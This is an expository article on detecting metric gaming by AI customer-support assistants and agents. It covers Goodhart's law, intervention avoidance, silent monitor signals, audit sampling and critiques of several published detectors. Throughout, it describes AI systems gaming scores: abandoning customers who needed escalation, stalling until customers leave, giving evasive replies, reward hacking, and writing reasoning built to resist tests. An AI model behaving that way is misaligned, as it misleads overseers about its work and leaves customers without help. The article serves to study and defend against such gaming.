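# Detecting metric gaming in automated quality scores: avoided interventions, silent signals and other warning signs

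## Quality scores and what it means to game one

An automated quality score is a number that a program computes to estimate how good a piece of work is. Companies score chatbots, call-centre conversations and computer code this way because nobody has time to read all of it. AI developers also train models on such scores, adjusting the models toward whatever raises the number. The designers of a score want it to track true quality, such as whether the customer's problem was solved or whether the code works. Metric gaming is raising the score in a way that leaves true quality unchanged or lowers it.

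### How a score is built

Customer support has most of the ingredients of a quality score, and some of these are plain rule checks. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent for a bank's referral programme, where software rejects any data request that names a non-existent offer. Two rejections in a row end the run, which then counts as a failure.

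Other ingredients need judgement, usually from a second language model that grades the conversation against a written rubric. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank makes such a judge. Three analysts label a set of conversations on a single point, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data, and their majority vote becomes the reference. An optimiser then rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to the analysts'. On held-out conversations, the tuned judges agreed with the reference 73–89% of the time, depending on the criterion. Before tuning, one judge model gave every test conversation the same verdict. Automated ratings match human ones less often on subjective criteria. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), they matched 76–92% of the time on objective points and about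 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

A score can also count warnings. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring program on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, that follows the chats an AI agent handles and flags those at risk of failing. A score can use customer behavior too, such as star ratings, whether customers come back, and whether they ever reach a human. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) defines the containment rate as the portion of conversations that a chatbot does not hand to a human for quality reasons. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists it among the industry's most common measures and cites a Forrester estimate of over $13 million saved in three years at 25% containment.

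These problems matter mainly because true quality is hard to observe. Customers rated only 17% of the 680,676 chats in Wang and colleagues' data. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform, and most of those ratings were fives. The absence of a complaint is also hard to interpret. Potteiger describes a customer who wrote politely about a stuck refund, thanked the agent, and then rated the exchange 1 out of 5. Under a contact-centre checklist in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), the grader should not mark an agent down if the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end of the call, so someone who has quietly given up can count as a success.

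Wang and colleagues also measure quality by whether the customer returned about the same issue within seven days. On the standardised chats that Alibaba opened to the AI agent, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, while the return rate showed no significant change. Whether service seems to have got worse therefore depends on the measure used.

An audit sample, in which experts check randomly drawn cases independently of the score, comes closest to measuring quality directly. Audits are slow and fallible. When Stoianov and colleagues' support-quality team labelled answers, each answer needed three reviews, and up to two more if the reviewers disagreed. A later recheck still found 40 answers in which the reviewers had missed an omission that the automated judge caught.

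### A running example

Suppose a company scores its customer-support assistant on each case, starting from 100 points. The assistant loses 50 points if it escalates the case, or hands the customer to a human, and 10 for every warning that a monitor raises. The company reports the average score. This design is reasonable, since escalations take up staff time and a warning often means trouble.

In an ordinary week, 1,000 cases arrive and 200 of them are beyond the assistant's abilities, so the need share (the share of all cases that need a human) is 20%. The assistant escalates 180 of those 200, a response share of 90%. We assume that it never escalates a case it could have solved, so the intervention rate (escalations divided by all cases) is 18%. With 100 warnings, the score is 90. A month later, the score is 94.5 because escalations have halved to 90 a week.

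One possible explanation is that engineers gave the assistant a tool for reissuing lost cards, so only 100 cases a week now exceed its abilities. It escalates 90 of those, so ten customers a week don't reach the human they needed, down from 20.

In the other history, the assistant's abilities haven't changed and 200 cases a week still need a human, but it escalates only 90 of them, so the response share has dropped to 45%. It sends the other 110 customers a polite paragraph about delivery times and closes the chat. This is intervention avoidance, which means that the score benefits from a fall in the response share or from steering away cases that would need an intervention. The score, the warning count and the intervention rate are the same in both histories.

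Escalations sometimes fall because the service has improved. Nubank's card-delivery agent gained, among other changes, the ability to reissue cards itself, which removed the handoff on its most common path. The share of customers served without a human rose by 29 percentage points and the bank's satisfaction score by 37. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers straight to humans, which lowers the share served without one. A company can therefore improve its score by escalating too rarely if escalation is penalized, or too often if only satisfaction is measured.

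### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it to control events. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* traces the idea from economics into management, education and AI testing. It reports that after test questions leaked into training data, some gains on public AI leaderboards reflected real ability and others mostly reflected familiarity with the test, and a single rise can combine real improvement with gaming.

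*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) offers early evidence from a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and explain their answers. The researchers had people rate the output of ten systems. They found that the automatic scores correlated poorly with those ratings and became less informative as the field used them more.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that break the link between score and quality. They often occur together.

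*Regressional* Goodhart is the one type nobody can avoid. The score can be written as M = G + noise, where G is true quality. Picking the highest M favors both high G and lucky noise, so the winner's true quality tends to be lower than its score. If G and the noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of the winner's lead over the average is, in expectation, luck. In the running example, the company tries twenty versions of the assistant for a week each and keeps the one with the highest score, which it got partly because it had an easy week.

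*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone checked the relationship between the metric and the goal. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had, or the world may work differently outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. When the assistant escalated between 15% and 25% of cases, fewer escalations went with better service, but at 3%, every further reduction means failing to escalate customers who needed a human.

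*Causal* Goodhart arises when the person in charge intervenes on the score, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks the score's connection to quality. For example, a teacher can alter students' grades without teaching them anything. The support company might notice that well-handled cases trigger few warnings and raise the threshold for a warning. Warnings would fall, but customers would get the same answers as before. An experiment by Stoianov and colleagues can be read as another example. Good human replies follow recognisable templates, so the team rewarded one version of their agent partly for following templates. A judge calibrated against human preferences favoured that version in 74.2% of non-tied votes. But on live traffic it closed fewer conversations without a human than the version they eventually deployed (78.6% against 84.4%), and experts found critical errors in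 more of its conversations (2.8% against 0.9%).

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own objective. The standard example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In the assistant's case, training rewards it for a high score, and it learns to keep asking clarifying questions until the customer leaves without an escalation. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, the observation that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it. This can happen whether or not a language model has goals in any rich sense, because it only requires a training process that searches for whatever raises the score.

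### Gaming, drift, noise and broken instruments

Scores also change for reasons other than gaming, including random noise. With 1,000 cases and an intervention rate of 18%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a drop to 17% could easily be noise, but a drop to 9% needs another explanation.

Drift is a change in the cases that arrive, or in the rules and systems around the assistant. If the courier fixes its delays, fewer customers need a human and the score rises, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Stoianov and colleagues ran two finished models on a sample of conversations logged two weeks after the original sample. The share of answers the judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 8.6% to 7.1% for one model and from 13.6% to 11.2% for the other. Neither model had changed, so the difference came from the conversations or from chance.

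Faulty review software can also distort a quality score. In Stoianov and colleagues' study, the software corrupted currency symbols, which led human reviewers to flag errors in 139 of 1,025 answers. Fixing the software would make the assistant appear to improve even if its answers stayed the same. Changing the judge can have an even larger effect. Four judge models graded the same agent's answers under the same instructions and flagged 8.6%, 9.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% of them. All four ranked that agent ahead of its rival, so the comparison held, but the absolute rate is close to meaningless unless the judge is named.

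A score can also rise because the service has improved. In a randomised test against the bank's older scripted bot, Stoianov and colleagues' agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. That figure alone fits either history in the running example, and the authors warn that closing a conversation does not necessarily mean resolving the customer's problem. But repeat contact within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, and experts found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's reviewed conversations against 25.9% of the old bot's, so the improvement looks real. The test lasted eight days, with about five weeks of monitoring afterwards, and the authors do not claim that the result would hold if customer requests or product rules changed.

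Gaming a score does not require intent. When the score is a training reward, AI researchers call gaming it reward hacking or specification gaming, and their usual definition refers to the designer's intent, not the agent's. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), for example, describes agents that exploit a badly specified objective and so violate what the designer wanted. The grading instructions in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tell the judge to look at what a response does and disregard any explanation that comes with it.

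One of Stoianov and colleagues' training runs shows that a model can learn to game a metric without being told to dodge questions. They rewarded one model only for making claims that its evidence supported, and another for completeness as well. The first model made fewer unsupported claims (the judge flagged 24.8% of its answers, against 32.5% for the second), but it also addressed the customer's need less often (61.8% of the time, against 68.3%). The researchers interpreted this as evasiveness. A short or partial reply contains little that can be wrong.

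### Interventions, signals and alarms

An intervention is any act that corrects, stops, escalates or hands over a piece of work, whether the system, a monitor or a person starts it. Of the 11,069 Taobao chats that the AI agent handled under supervision, the monitor escalated 44.1% because the request exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in another 12.3%, bringing the intervention rate to 65%.

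Some interventions help customers more than others. After the technical escalations, customers fared about as well as those served by humans throughout. After the emotional ones, which tended to come late in the chat, customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same issue, and their ratings were 0.93 points lower. A falling intervention rate may therefore mean fewer interventions that worked or fewer that came too late to help.

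An escalation also doesn't always mark a failure. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examined a model that could report defects in its programming problems. In 10 of the 24 episodes in which it escalated, the model also submitted a correct solution. A flat penalty on escalation would have penalized those 10 episodes too.

A monitor uses inputs such as warnings, judge verdicts and customer ratings. An input that still fires or varies is an active signal. Nubank's untuned judge was not an active signal because it gave every conversation the same verdict, whether the conversation was good or bad. Signal collapse is a sharp fall in the number of active signals, whatever the cause. If seven of the support company's ten warnings have not fired for a month, the assistant may have improved, the logging may have failed, or the assistant may have shifted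 to phrasings that the warnings do not match.

A detector is an automated monitor that raises an alarm when a score's rise looks like gaming. Its detection rate is the share of gamed cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Potteiger's figures show how the two interact, although they concern detecting unhappy customers, and the author's company, Dimension Labs, supplies the platform that did the labelling. A language model's estimate of satisfaction caught 31% of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Only 9% of the rated conversations were bad, so roughly half of the alarms were false. If 1% had been bad, with both rates unchanged, fewer than one alarm in ten would have been right. A detector's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how rare gaming is, and gaming may well be rarer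 than unhappy customers.

In the running example, the company sees a score of 94.5 and half as many escalations, and it cannot afford to have experts reread every case. The 110 abandoned customers leave traces elsewhere, perhaps in repeat contacts, in warnings that have stopped appearing, or in a small audit sample. Which of these traces distinguishes a gamed score from a real improvement, and how often does it wrongly flag an assistant that has improved?

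## How detectors compute the warning signs

Monitoring tools already collect most of the numbers a gaming detector would use. AWS advises companies to record an AI agent's escalation rate, task completion rate and similar figures for two to four weeks as a baseline for spotting anomalies. Alerts on the score itself help less. Metric gaming raises the score, but one of the ready-made alerts in Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* fires when an agent's evaluation score falls too low.

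When a quality score rises, a detector has to look for other changes that accompany the rise. Three candidates are a falling intervention rate, intervention avoidance (hard cases stop getting help, or stop arriving) and signal collapse (many of the monitor's inputs stop registering activity at the same time).

These names are descriptive labels, not standard terms, and no published detector appears to have computed exactly these three and reported validating them. Even "intervention rate" varies in meaning. *StepShield* (2026), which deals with AI agents that break rules partway through a task, defines the Early Intervention Rate as the share of detected rogue runs that the detector flagged within a set number of steps of the first violation. This measures how quickly a detector flags violations, not how often customers reach a human.

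Published designs are good evidence of what developers build, but much weaker evidence that the alarms are accurate, because the designers have mostly not tested them on known cases of gaming.

### Why an intervention rate falls

To use the rate as a warning sign, a monitor compares each period's rate with a baseline. For example, an assistant slightly less attentive than the one in the running example handles 1,000 cases, of which 200 need human help and 160 get it, a rate of 16%. In a later period, also with 1,000 cases, the rate is 8%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop.

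If every intervention goes to a case that needs one, then

intervention rate = need share × response share

The rate is the share of customers who need help multiplied by the share of those who get it. At the start, it is 20% × 80% = 16%. The later rate of 8% could be 10% × 80%, if the assistant has improved so that only 100 customers need help and 80 get it. It could also be 20% × 40%, if 200 customers still need help and only 80 get it. The company knows the rate but neither factor, and collecting more data on the rate will not change that.

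An assistant can also avoid hard cases by turning them away, and then even the response share looks good. Suppose it opens by telling 100 of the 200 customers with hard problems that it doesn't handle their kind of request, and the software never logs those chats as cases. The company then records 900 cases, and 80 of the 100 that need help get it. Hospitals that turn away risky patients to protect their published results create the same problem.

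| | Before | Improvement | Avoidance | Hard cases turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cases needing help | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Cases getting it | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Intervention rate | 16% | 8% | 8% | 8.9% |
| Response share | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Cases left alone | 840 | 920 | 920 | 820 |
| Missed among them | 40 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Expected misses in an audit of 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

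The last column is nearly identical to the improvement column, except for the number of cases handled. To catch this kind of avoidance, the company would need to count everyone who tried to reach it, not only the people whose chats became cases.

The identity also leaves out needless interventions. The full rate is need share × response share, plus the share of cases that need no help × the fraction of those that get it anyway. If the original assistant had also escalated 5% of the 800 cases it could have solved, the extra 40 escalations would have raised the rate to 20%. Teaching it to stop would lower the rate to 16% without depriving anyone of help they needed, but a detector that uses only the rate might raise an alarm. Reviewers can check for needless escalations by sampling the escalated cases. In this example, a fifth of them would be needless before the retraining.

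### Auditing the cases left alone

The company's records show the same 8% intervention rate whether the assistant improved or is avoiding escalation: 80 interventions and 920 cases in which nobody stepped in. Auditing the 920 can distinguish the two explanations. If the assistant improved, 20 of those cases contain a customer who needed help and didn't get it, compared with 120 if it is avoiding escalation. An audit sample of 100 would therefore turn up about 2 such cases if the assistant improved and about 13 if it is avoiding escalation.

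If the company raises an alarm when reviewers find six or more misses, and the reviewers make no mistakes, it would wrongly flag the improved assistant about 1.5% of the time and overlook the avoiding one about 0.5% of the time. The company can also use the audit to estimate the response share. If reviewers find 13 misses in 100, there are about 120 in all 920. Adding the 80 customers who got help gives 200 who needed it, so the estimated response share is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The detector measures intervention avoidance as a fall in this estimate from its baseline of 80%.

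Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the response share had fallen from 80% to 70%, with the same 200 customers needing help, an audit of 100 untouched cases would find about 7 misses instead of about 5. The number of misses in a sample of that size varies by more than two from one draw to the next.

The estimate also depends on reviewers agreeing about which cases needed help. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) compares people's judgements of when an autonomous AI agent needed intervention and what type it needed. One annotator used "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags, yet agreement on that label was below chance for every pair of annotators. Agreement on "pause" was at or below chance. People and detectors agreed more with each other about roughly where in the run the trouble lay. There were few labels, but the result favours asking reviewers a coarse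 question, such as whether a human should have taken over at any point in the chat.

A company need not wait for one large audit. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinicians check random cases already graded by an AI judge, and that a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart track how often they disagree with it. In its basic form the chart keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

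Here x_t is the number of problems found in period t, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. Suppose the support company's reviewers read 25 untouched cases a week, with k set to 1.5 and an alarm at 4. With the improved assistant, they find about half a miss a week, and the total stays near zero. With the avoiding assistant, they find about 3.3 misses a week, so the total grows by about 1.8 a week and typically passes 4 in the third week.

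The clinical proposal uses a risk-adjusted version, which accounts for some patients being harder to treat than others. According to the proposal, disagreement can also rise because the mix of cases has changed. An alarm should prompt people to review the system, the judge, the grading rubric and the case mix together.

An overall average can hide a metric's failures in particular groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a quick metric can stand in for a slow one, looks for groups in which the quick metric gives the wrong signal. It suggests that a metric that tracks the real outcome well overall but badly in some groups may be an early warning of a Goodhart effect. If all 120 missed customers in the 1,000-case example were asking about refunds, and 150 of the 920 untouched chats concerned refunds, reading 20 of those 150 would reveal about 16 misses.

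### Counting signals

To detect signal collapse, a monitor counts how often each input signal fired over a set period, or checks whether it varied at all, and reports how many signals were active. The support company had ten warning signals, so a drop from ten active signals to three would stand out.

The baseline for each signal has to reflect the length of the period and how often the signal used to fire. A warning that fires three times a week on average will be silent in about 5% of weeks by chance. With ten independent warnings of that kind, at least one will be silent in about 40% of weeks. A warning that fires once a fortnight on average is silent in most weeks, so one silent week means very little.

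A plain count also ignores how unevenly the alarms fall. If one signal produces nearly all of them, the others are technically active but add little. The effective number of signals takes this into account. With p_i standing for signal i's share of all alarms,

effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The negated sum is the entropy of the alarm shares, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Six signals with equal shares give an effective number of 6. If one signal accounts for 90% of alarms and the other five for 2% each, the entropy is 0.49 and the effective number is about 1.6, although all six are still active.

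The effective number can fall even when no signal has gone silent. Suppose six warnings each fire 20 times a week until an engineer loosens the rule for one of them, which then fires 900 times a week. That warning now accounts for 90% of alarms and the others for 2% each, so the effective number drops from 6 to 1.6, even though the other five fire as often as before. The effective number can also stay the same when every signal declines. If each of the six warnings drops from 100 alarms a week to one, the shares stay equal and the effective number stays at 6. A useful report would give the effective number together with the count of active signals and the total number of alarms.

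Neither number accounts for signals that duplicate each other, so two warnings that always fire on the same chats count as two. This could matter for panels of AI judges, which often share an underlying model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, studied 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules rather than a model. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using different models significantly weakened the link between their failures, but also using different vendors made no significant further difference. The agents were carrying out tasks rather than judging them, so the 90% figure may not apply to judges. Still, six judges that share a model probably provide much less evidence than six independent ones.

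### Innocent reasons for silence

A real improvement tends to stop only the warnings related to it. If the company fixes the reissue of lost cards, complaints about lost cards should fade while warnings about refunds and delivery times continue. When seven unrelated warnings stop in the same week, a shared cause, such as a logging fault or a change in how the assistant phrases its replies, is more likely than seven separate improvements.

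A signal is saturated when it reaches an extreme and stays there. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* describes triggers that detect a state rather than a particular moment. Such a trigger can correctly detect that a run is going badly without helping to decide when to step in. Similarly, a frustration meter that hits its maximum in every refund chat doesn't distinguish one refund chat from another.

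Sensors can also break. For example, if a developer renames a field in the chat log, the warning that reads that field stops firing. A sensor can also keep producing output that carries no information, as Nubank's untuned judge did. The usual test is to plant a fault that should trigger the warning and check whether it does.

Filtering upstream is harder to notice because every component may be working. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, notes that a check can stay active but never fire because earlier constraints have removed the cases that would trigger it. A filter can also remove warnings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) quotes the instructions of a code-review tool that screens comments before programmers see them. According to them, a wrong comment that gets through wastes a few seconds of the reviewer's time, while a correct comment that is filtered out is lost without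 anyone knowing. To detect these losses, a company has to count warnings both before and after the filter.

### Qualixar OS and its four rules

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that designs and runs teams of AI agents. A panel of judge models scores each team's output. If the panel rejects the output, the software redesigns the team and tries again. It also records which designs have done well so that it can favour them later. Because this process selects for whatever the judges approve of, the software includes a module that monitors four quantities to detect Goodhart effects.

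The first warning sign is low entropy across the judge models. The module treats a value below 0.3 as a sign of gaming. The rationale is that highly divergent scores lower the entropy, and that an output that scores well with only one judge is probably exploiting that judge. The suspicion is reasonable, but the test seems to be reversed. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhardwaj defines entropy as H = −Σ p_i log p_i and uses it to measure disagreement, so more disagreement means a higher value.

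If p_i is the share of judges who return verdict i and the logarithms are natural, the entropy is 0 when three judges all approve and 0.64 when two approve and one rejects. The largest panel in Qualixar OS has five judges, and even a four-to-one split gives 0.50. If votes are weighted equally, the entropy falls below 0.3 only when the panel is unanimous. The rule would therefore flag good work that every judge approves of and pass the split verdict that Bhardwaj wants to catch.

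If p_i is instead judge i's share of all the points awarded, the rule works in the right direction, because equal scores give the highest entropy and divergent ones lower it. But it would rarely fire, because the threshold is very hard to reach. With three judges, one would have to award about 93% of the points, for example by scoring 0.95 when the others score 0.04 and 0.03. Bhardwaj does not specify whether the module uses this calculation or the first one, which gets the direction wrong.

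The calibration rule compares the judges' stated confidence with their observed accuracy over the last 50 evaluations and warns when the gap exceeds 0.15. Judges who state 90% confidence would trigger it if they were right less than 75% of the time. For a judge that states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, chance produces a gap that large in roughly 1% of sets of 50 evaluations, so the threshold seems sensible. But the rule works only if someone knows which verdicts were right, and a company with a steady supply of correct answers could check the quality score against them directly.

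The score inflation rule fires when judge scores keep rising, and rise more than 1.5 times as fast as the system's reward model predicts. If the reward model predicts a gain of 4 points, the threshold is 6, so a steady rise of 9 points triggers the rule. Of the four rules, this one comes closest to checking scores against an independent measure, but it works only if the reward model's predictions are independent of the judges. Qualixar OS learns from a composite reward that it records after judging. If the judges' verdicts feed into that reward, gaming raises both the scores and the predictions, and the ratio between them hardly changes.

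Diversity collapse means that redesigned teams converge on a few configurations that the judges score highly. Bhardwaj gives no threshold for it. We would also expect convergence when a search finds a design that works, so this rule can't distinguish a good design from one that merely scores well without outside evidence of quality.

The module sorts its findings into four risk levels: none, low, medium and high. At medium it logs a warning and replaces the judge model. At high it discards the evaluation round and runs it again with a new panel. Replacing a judge is a reasonable way to disrupt an exploit that works on only one model. But as Stoianov and colleagues' comparison of four judges showed, changing the judge can move the score sharply even when the work stays the same, so the score inflation rule would need a new baseline after a replacement.

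A separate monitor checks whether each judge's scores have drifted by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their current distribution and a reference distribution. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The monitor suspends a judge when the divergence exceeds 0.877, a limit that allows very large shifts. For example, if a judge used to give half of all outputs a 6 and half a 7, and now gives half a 7 and half an 8, every score may have risen by a point, but the divergence is only 0.5 and the judge keeps its vote. If the software uses natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the monitor can never suspend a judge.

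Bhardwaj took the figure from an earlier framework, AgentAssert, and reports that it came from calibration on 18,000 agent sessions. The paper also uses the same symbol, Θ, for AgentAssert's reliability index. A reliability index and an upper limit on divergence are different quantities, so a good value for one has no obvious meaning for the other.

None of this has been tested on gaming. Bhardwaj reports 2,821 passing software tests and a perfect result on 20 tasks chosen for the purpose, but no detection or false alarm rate for the module. He chose the default thresholds "conservatively to minimize false positives". The module needs at least 50 evaluations before its entropy and calibration figures are reliable, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that this may be too slow to catch early gaming in systems that run few tasks. In a small trial of the self-improvement loop, on ten tasks with three rounds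 each, average scores fell from 0.564 to 0.519, a change that was not statistically significant, so there was no rising score to investigate.

Qualixar OS also sends a task to a human after five redesigns, or when the cost exceeds three times the budget. The frequency of these handoffs would be an intervention rate in the ordinary sense, but none of the four rules uses it.

### When no news counts as good news

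Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes open-source software that keeps trust and risk scores for AI agents. It watches for misconduct, such as calls to forbidden tools and leaks of private data, and its purpose is not to detect metric gaming. Its formula is useful here because it shows what happens when a score depends on logged events:

rogue score = min(50, Σ w_s · log₂(1 + c_s))

For each kind of event s, c_s is the number logged in the past 24 hours (the default period) and w_s is a weight. The logarithm keeps a burst of similar events from dominating the total. With a weight of 5, one event adds 5 points and ten events of the same kind add about 17. KYA adds the result to a fixed score that reflects the agent's configuration, including its tools, its data access and how closely humans supervise it.

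When the log is empty, every c_s is 0 and so is the rogue score. This can happen because the agent behaved well all day, because the monitors failed to recognise its misconduct, or because its logging broke in the morning. Similarly, the support company's quality score deducts no points for an assistant's evasions if they match no warning.

In Quadri's own test, KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 (89%) of 1,200 attack attempts generated with two standard security-testing tools. The other 132 triggered no signal, so they added nothing to the rogue score. This gives a rough idea of how often misconduct goes unrecorded, but the 89% is not a detection rate for gaming, because the test used deliberate attacks, many of them attempts to trick an agent into breaking its rules. The weights in the formula come from expert judgement, governance literature and security tests. Quadri lists calibrating them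 on real incidents as future work.

KYA keeps a second score, for trust, that starts at 50 out of 100. It drops 3 points for each attempt to use a tool outside the agent's permitted set and 10 for a data leak. Four out-of-scope attempts lower the score to 38, which KYA classes as risky. The score recovers with time, so it rises again if nothing further reaches the log, whether the agent stopped misbehaving or only stopped getting caught. KYA also has a live alarm, but it goes off only when signals arrive faster than in the previous hour, so a sudden drop in signals does not trigger it.

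The software also keeps scoring when certain monitoring services, including its central collector, are unreachable. This is reasonable, since few companies would want a monitoring outage to stop their agents. But if the outage also keeps events out of the log, the score will look better than it should. Marking such a score as incomplete would be an easy improvement.

Quadri treats missing information differently in the fixed part of the score, where an agent with an unknown input source gets more risk points than one that declares an external source, on the grounds that a declaration is informative and its absence is suspicious. Applying the same principle to the event log would add risk when a signal that normally fires every day has been silent for a week. This would also penalise agents that had improved, so it makes more sense to treat the silence as a reason to investigate than as proof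 of gaming.

### Flagging work that cannot be tested

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for written solutions to mathematics problems. The score works without an answer key and is meant to detect correct answers reached through bad reasoning. In the paper's example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The solution calculates 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct profit of $15.

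The score has four parts. The first estimates whether each step follows from the ones before it, and the second whether the reasoning supports the answer. For the other two, the model solves the problem 16 more times. The software measures how far the answers agree, and how similar the reasoning is among the solutions that reach the most common answer. Answer agreement is 1 minus the entropy of the answers, scaled so that complete agreement gives 1. Lower entropy therefore means more agreement, which is the usual relationship, but *Qualixar OS* explains it the other way round.

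In this design, an "intervention" is a deliberate edit to one reasoning step, which tests whether the answer depends on that step. The software might change an intermediate result from 15 to 20, predict which way the answer should move, and then have a model read the altered reasoning and give an answer. If the answer doesn't move, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

An edit counts only if it changes exactly one claim, alters at most 20% of the step's wording by default, leaves the rest of the solution untouched, and does not reveal the expected answer. Either a symbolic checker or two independent validators must approve it before anyone sees its effect. If fewer than two edits pass, the software gives no score, however convincing the solution looks. Rejected edits do not count against the solution, but the software logs a reason for each rejection.

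A model with information about the test could write reasoning that resists it, for example by making the same claim in several forms so that changing one has no effect. Shukla and colleagues expect long, repetitive reasoning to raise the judges' confidence while making valid edits harder to find. Their rules treat this as an abstention, which extra text cannot turn into a pass. They also treat a rise in rejected edits as a separate warning sign. A solution that yields too little evidence cannot pass, unlike in KYA, where evidence that never reaches the log adds no risk.

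The score is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the components together, so strong results on three components cannot make up for a complete failure on the fourth. If three components are at 0.9 and the fourth is at 0, an ordinary average with equal weights is still 0.68, while the geometric mean is practically 0.

Customer support could borrow the idea by recording some chats as "could not assess". An evasive reply like those in Stoianov and colleagues' training experiment scores well under a rule that deducts points for errors, but an abstention rule would put it in a separate pile. If that pile grows from 5% of chats to 20% while the score rises, the company has a reason to read some of them. The growth might have an innocent cause, such as customers asking vaguer questions or a fault in the software that splits replies into claims, and the logged reasons for rejection can help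 identify it.

A detector that frequently abstains leaves much of the work unscored. For planning, Shukla and colleagues assume that each edit has a 55% chance of passing, independently of the others. The software would then abstain on 42.5% of solutions with three attempts per solution, and on 13.1% with five. They consider an abstention rate of around 40% tolerable for selective audits of important work but too high for continuous scoring. They have specified a pilot on 100 problems and a larger study in advance but have reported results from neither, so there is no evidence yet on how often honest solutions would fail to qualify for a score.

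## What theory says a detector can and cannot establish

A simple equation shows why a detector needs evidence from outside the score:

score = true quality + exploitable error + noise

Exploitable error is the part of the score that a system can raise without doing better work, such as the 50 points the support assistant keeps by closing a chat it should have escalated. Averaging the score over enough cases removes the noise, but leaves only the sum of the other two terms.

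When the support company's score rises from 90 to 94.5, quality may have risen by 4.5 points while the error stayed the same, or fallen by 5 points while the error rose by 9.5. Any history of scores, however long, is consistent with the error never having changed and also with quality never having changed. Statisticians would call quality unidentified in this case, meaning that even an unlimited number of scores would not reveal it.

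A second measurement helps only if improvement and gaming affect it differently. The intervention rate doesn't help, because both lower it. Misses among the cases left alone do help, and so does an audit of quality if the reviewers aren't misled by the same polite paragraphs that inflate the score. The rise in the score minus the rise in the audit result then estimates the rise in exploitable error. But if each audit has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two audits has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 4.5-point rise in the score that came entirely from gaming could still look like chance.

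An audit also covers only the versions that exist. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. It draws on mathematical results about selecting for very high scores. The outcome seems to depend on whether true quality or the discrepancy between score and quality has the heavier tail (more frequent extreme values). Further selection helps if quality has the heavier tail, because the top scorers are then mostly good. If the discrepancy does, the top scorers are increasingly versions with enormous scoring errors, and selection becomes useless or harmful.

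The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Developers can't check which case they are in, because they can't write the true goal as a formula. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a score leaves many aspects of quality unmeasured. That reason is plausible, but it doesn't establish how heavy the tails are. A company with regular audits could still notice the break after it happened.

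### When a score is safe to optimise

The company wouldn't need a detector if raising the score could never lower quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this property a formal definition for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a numerical reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy reward is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

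J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

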